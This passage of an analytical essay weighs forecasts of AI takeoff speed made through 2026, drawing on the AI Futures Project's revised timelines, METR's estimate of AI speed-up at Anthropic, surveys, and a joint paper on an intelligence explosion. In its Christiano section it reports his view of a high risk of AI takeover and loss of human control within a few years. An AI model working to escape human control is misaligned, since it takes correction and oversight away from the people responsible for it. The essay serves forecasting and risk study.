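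But an article on Second Thoughts objects that the average mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction.

For takeoff, uplift is the most important item in the grading, because it measures the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project explains that it started from too high a figure because METR had not yet published its trial with software developers. By late 2025, uplift had reached roughly the level the project had assumed for early 2025. The low grade therefore came partly from a mistaken starting point, which makes it weaker evidence of how fast uplift was growing.

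Nine months after the grading, the quantity that had been furthest behind seemed to be ahead. This is at least partly because the two assessments aren't comparable. The February grade concerned how much AI helps researchers, whereas the November statement concerns the total pace of progress at one company, which METR inferred largely from benchmarks. The feedback loop may also have strengthened very quickly in 2026.

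On another measure, *AI 2027* looks much too fast. Naam finds that AI's real work at OpenAI and Google falls far short of the task lengths the scenario projects, and the gap is growing. So whether the scenario is too fast or too slow depends on the measure.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By April, the group was moving its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

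The April change came partly from new data, which led both forecasters to assume that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. It also came partly from judgement, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon AI would need to automate coding from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this lower estimate alone brings the date forward by about six months.

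In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) adopted a method that relies less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extend that growth to the level they associate with full coding automation. Their dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029.

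Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. METR's central guesses imply that AI makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

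They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
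| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Davidson also points to 2027, provided that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, so it can give a date in 2027 without a singularity. That date depends on whether the growth in research taste is real and whether the human level is as close as the group thinks. What happens afterwards depends much more on the feedback loop.

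The earliest date is the least convincing. If fewer than 4% of a model's runs match what happened, the model itself may be wrong, and the runs that do match share its faults. The group looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion. It also published quickly and said the modelling might contain mistakes, though it thought they were unlikely to change the main result.

All the dates also depend on how reliable METR's central guess is. METR's range for the total speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's own contribution at a factor of about 1.2 to 2.1. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which is consistent with the lower figure.

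### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of continuous takeoff, and he now thinks progress could become extremely fast very soon. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. In lectures earlier that month (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. The lectures concern loss of human control, which is a different event from fast progress, though he thinks fast progress makes loss of control more likely.

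AI's recent performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, along with recent evidence from METR and Anthropic, changed his mind, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He added that even before this year's data, progress had been much faster than he anticipated. In the lectures he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could give the probability of a takeover, so any number is a subjective opinion.

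The new forecasts are compatible with his old theory, because superintelligence could arrive soon without a sudden jump. He always expected AI that speeds up research somewhat to come before AI that speeds it up radically, and METR's finding, if correct, describes such an intermediate stage.

They fit his 2018 test less well. Suppose superintelligence arrives in late 2027 and world output then doubles within a year. At a growth rate of about 3%, output would have risen only 13% in the preceding four years. No four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast by his definition. It would count as slow only if the economy took several years to respond. AI capability could therefore grow continuously without giving the long economic warning he once expected.

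### Other forecasts and surveys

Other people who follow the same evidence give later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose estimate of r for chess programs was below the threshold for acceleration. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

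Some forecasters had changed their minds before METR's report. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The same blog's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had moved towards a later date. It calculated that AI was about four years from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability, if horizons doubled every 170 days.

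A broader survey gives much later dates, but it is older. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

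| Forecast | When made | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey | Late 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Redwood Research's forecaster | Before METR's report | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nothing slows development | About one in three within a year |
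| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts | About 20% before 2029 |

The survey is about three years older than the November forecasts, and its question about every task covers physical as well as white-collar work. Both differences explain part of the gap. METR's report can't explain all of the rest, because in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

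Surveys of arrival dates are weak evidence about takeoff speed, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 might also expect it to become superintelligent within weeks. AI Impacts did ask about takeoff speed in its first such survey, in 2016. In that survey, now ten years old, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of matching them.

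### The joint paper of September 2026

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on the automation of AI research. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that in one of the paper's scenarios a year's worth of advances takes only weeks. If it took four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as before, compared with the doubling METR later estimated at Anthropic. The paper also forecasts that, once AI reaches expert level in research, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

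The paper calls an explosion far from certain. Shortages of computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs or difficulties with automation could prevent it. Physics-grounded models include several of the same limits. The paper therefore supports taking rapid acceleration seriously, but doesn't endorse any one family of models. It appeared five weeks before METR's report, so it is not a reaction to that evidence.

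### How much weight the forecasts deserve

The forecasts of November 2026 are less independent than their number suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle in which, for example, Christiano is married to Cotra, who works at METR. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single reason they changed their forecast, and Christiano also cites it. Other writers then cite these forecasters. The day after Christiano's interview, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had added to his reasons for expecting transformation sooner. If METR's redacted evidence is misleading, many of these forecasts would be wrong for the same reason.

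People inside AI companies know things that outsiders can't check, but they also have interests. Predictions of rapid progress can attract investors, but can also invite regulation that a company may or may not want. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that their paper is about. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although he was speaking for himself. In April, the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers expected automated research sooner than it did, and gave their claims only a little weight. METR's finding suggests that those claims deserved somewhat more. Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027 will soon provide a harder test of insiders' forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this prediction was unlikely to come true.

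AI Impacts' survey draws on a much wider group, so the errors of any one circle affect it less. But many respondents have no inside information, and the survey predates all the evidence that changed the November forecasts. Its forecast also moved by 13 years between two surveys a year apart, which suggests that such answers are unstable. The forecasts for 2027 could still be too early even if 2047 is too late.

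A missed date would be only modest evidence against a forecaster's view. *AI #194* points out that events should happen later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion before 2029 is 60% and Erdil's is 20%. If none occurs by then, the odds should shift twofold towards Erdil's view, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. If one does occur, the odds should shift threefold towards Kokotajlo's view.

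A wrong date is even weaker evidence against a whole family of models, since changing a few inputs moves the family's dates by years. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts both earlier and later within a year while keeping the same basic model. A model that predicts a singularity can also get the date wrong and still explain part of the past. Von Foerster's date for an infinite human population has passed, but Kremer's explanation of why population growth once accelerated does not depend on that date.
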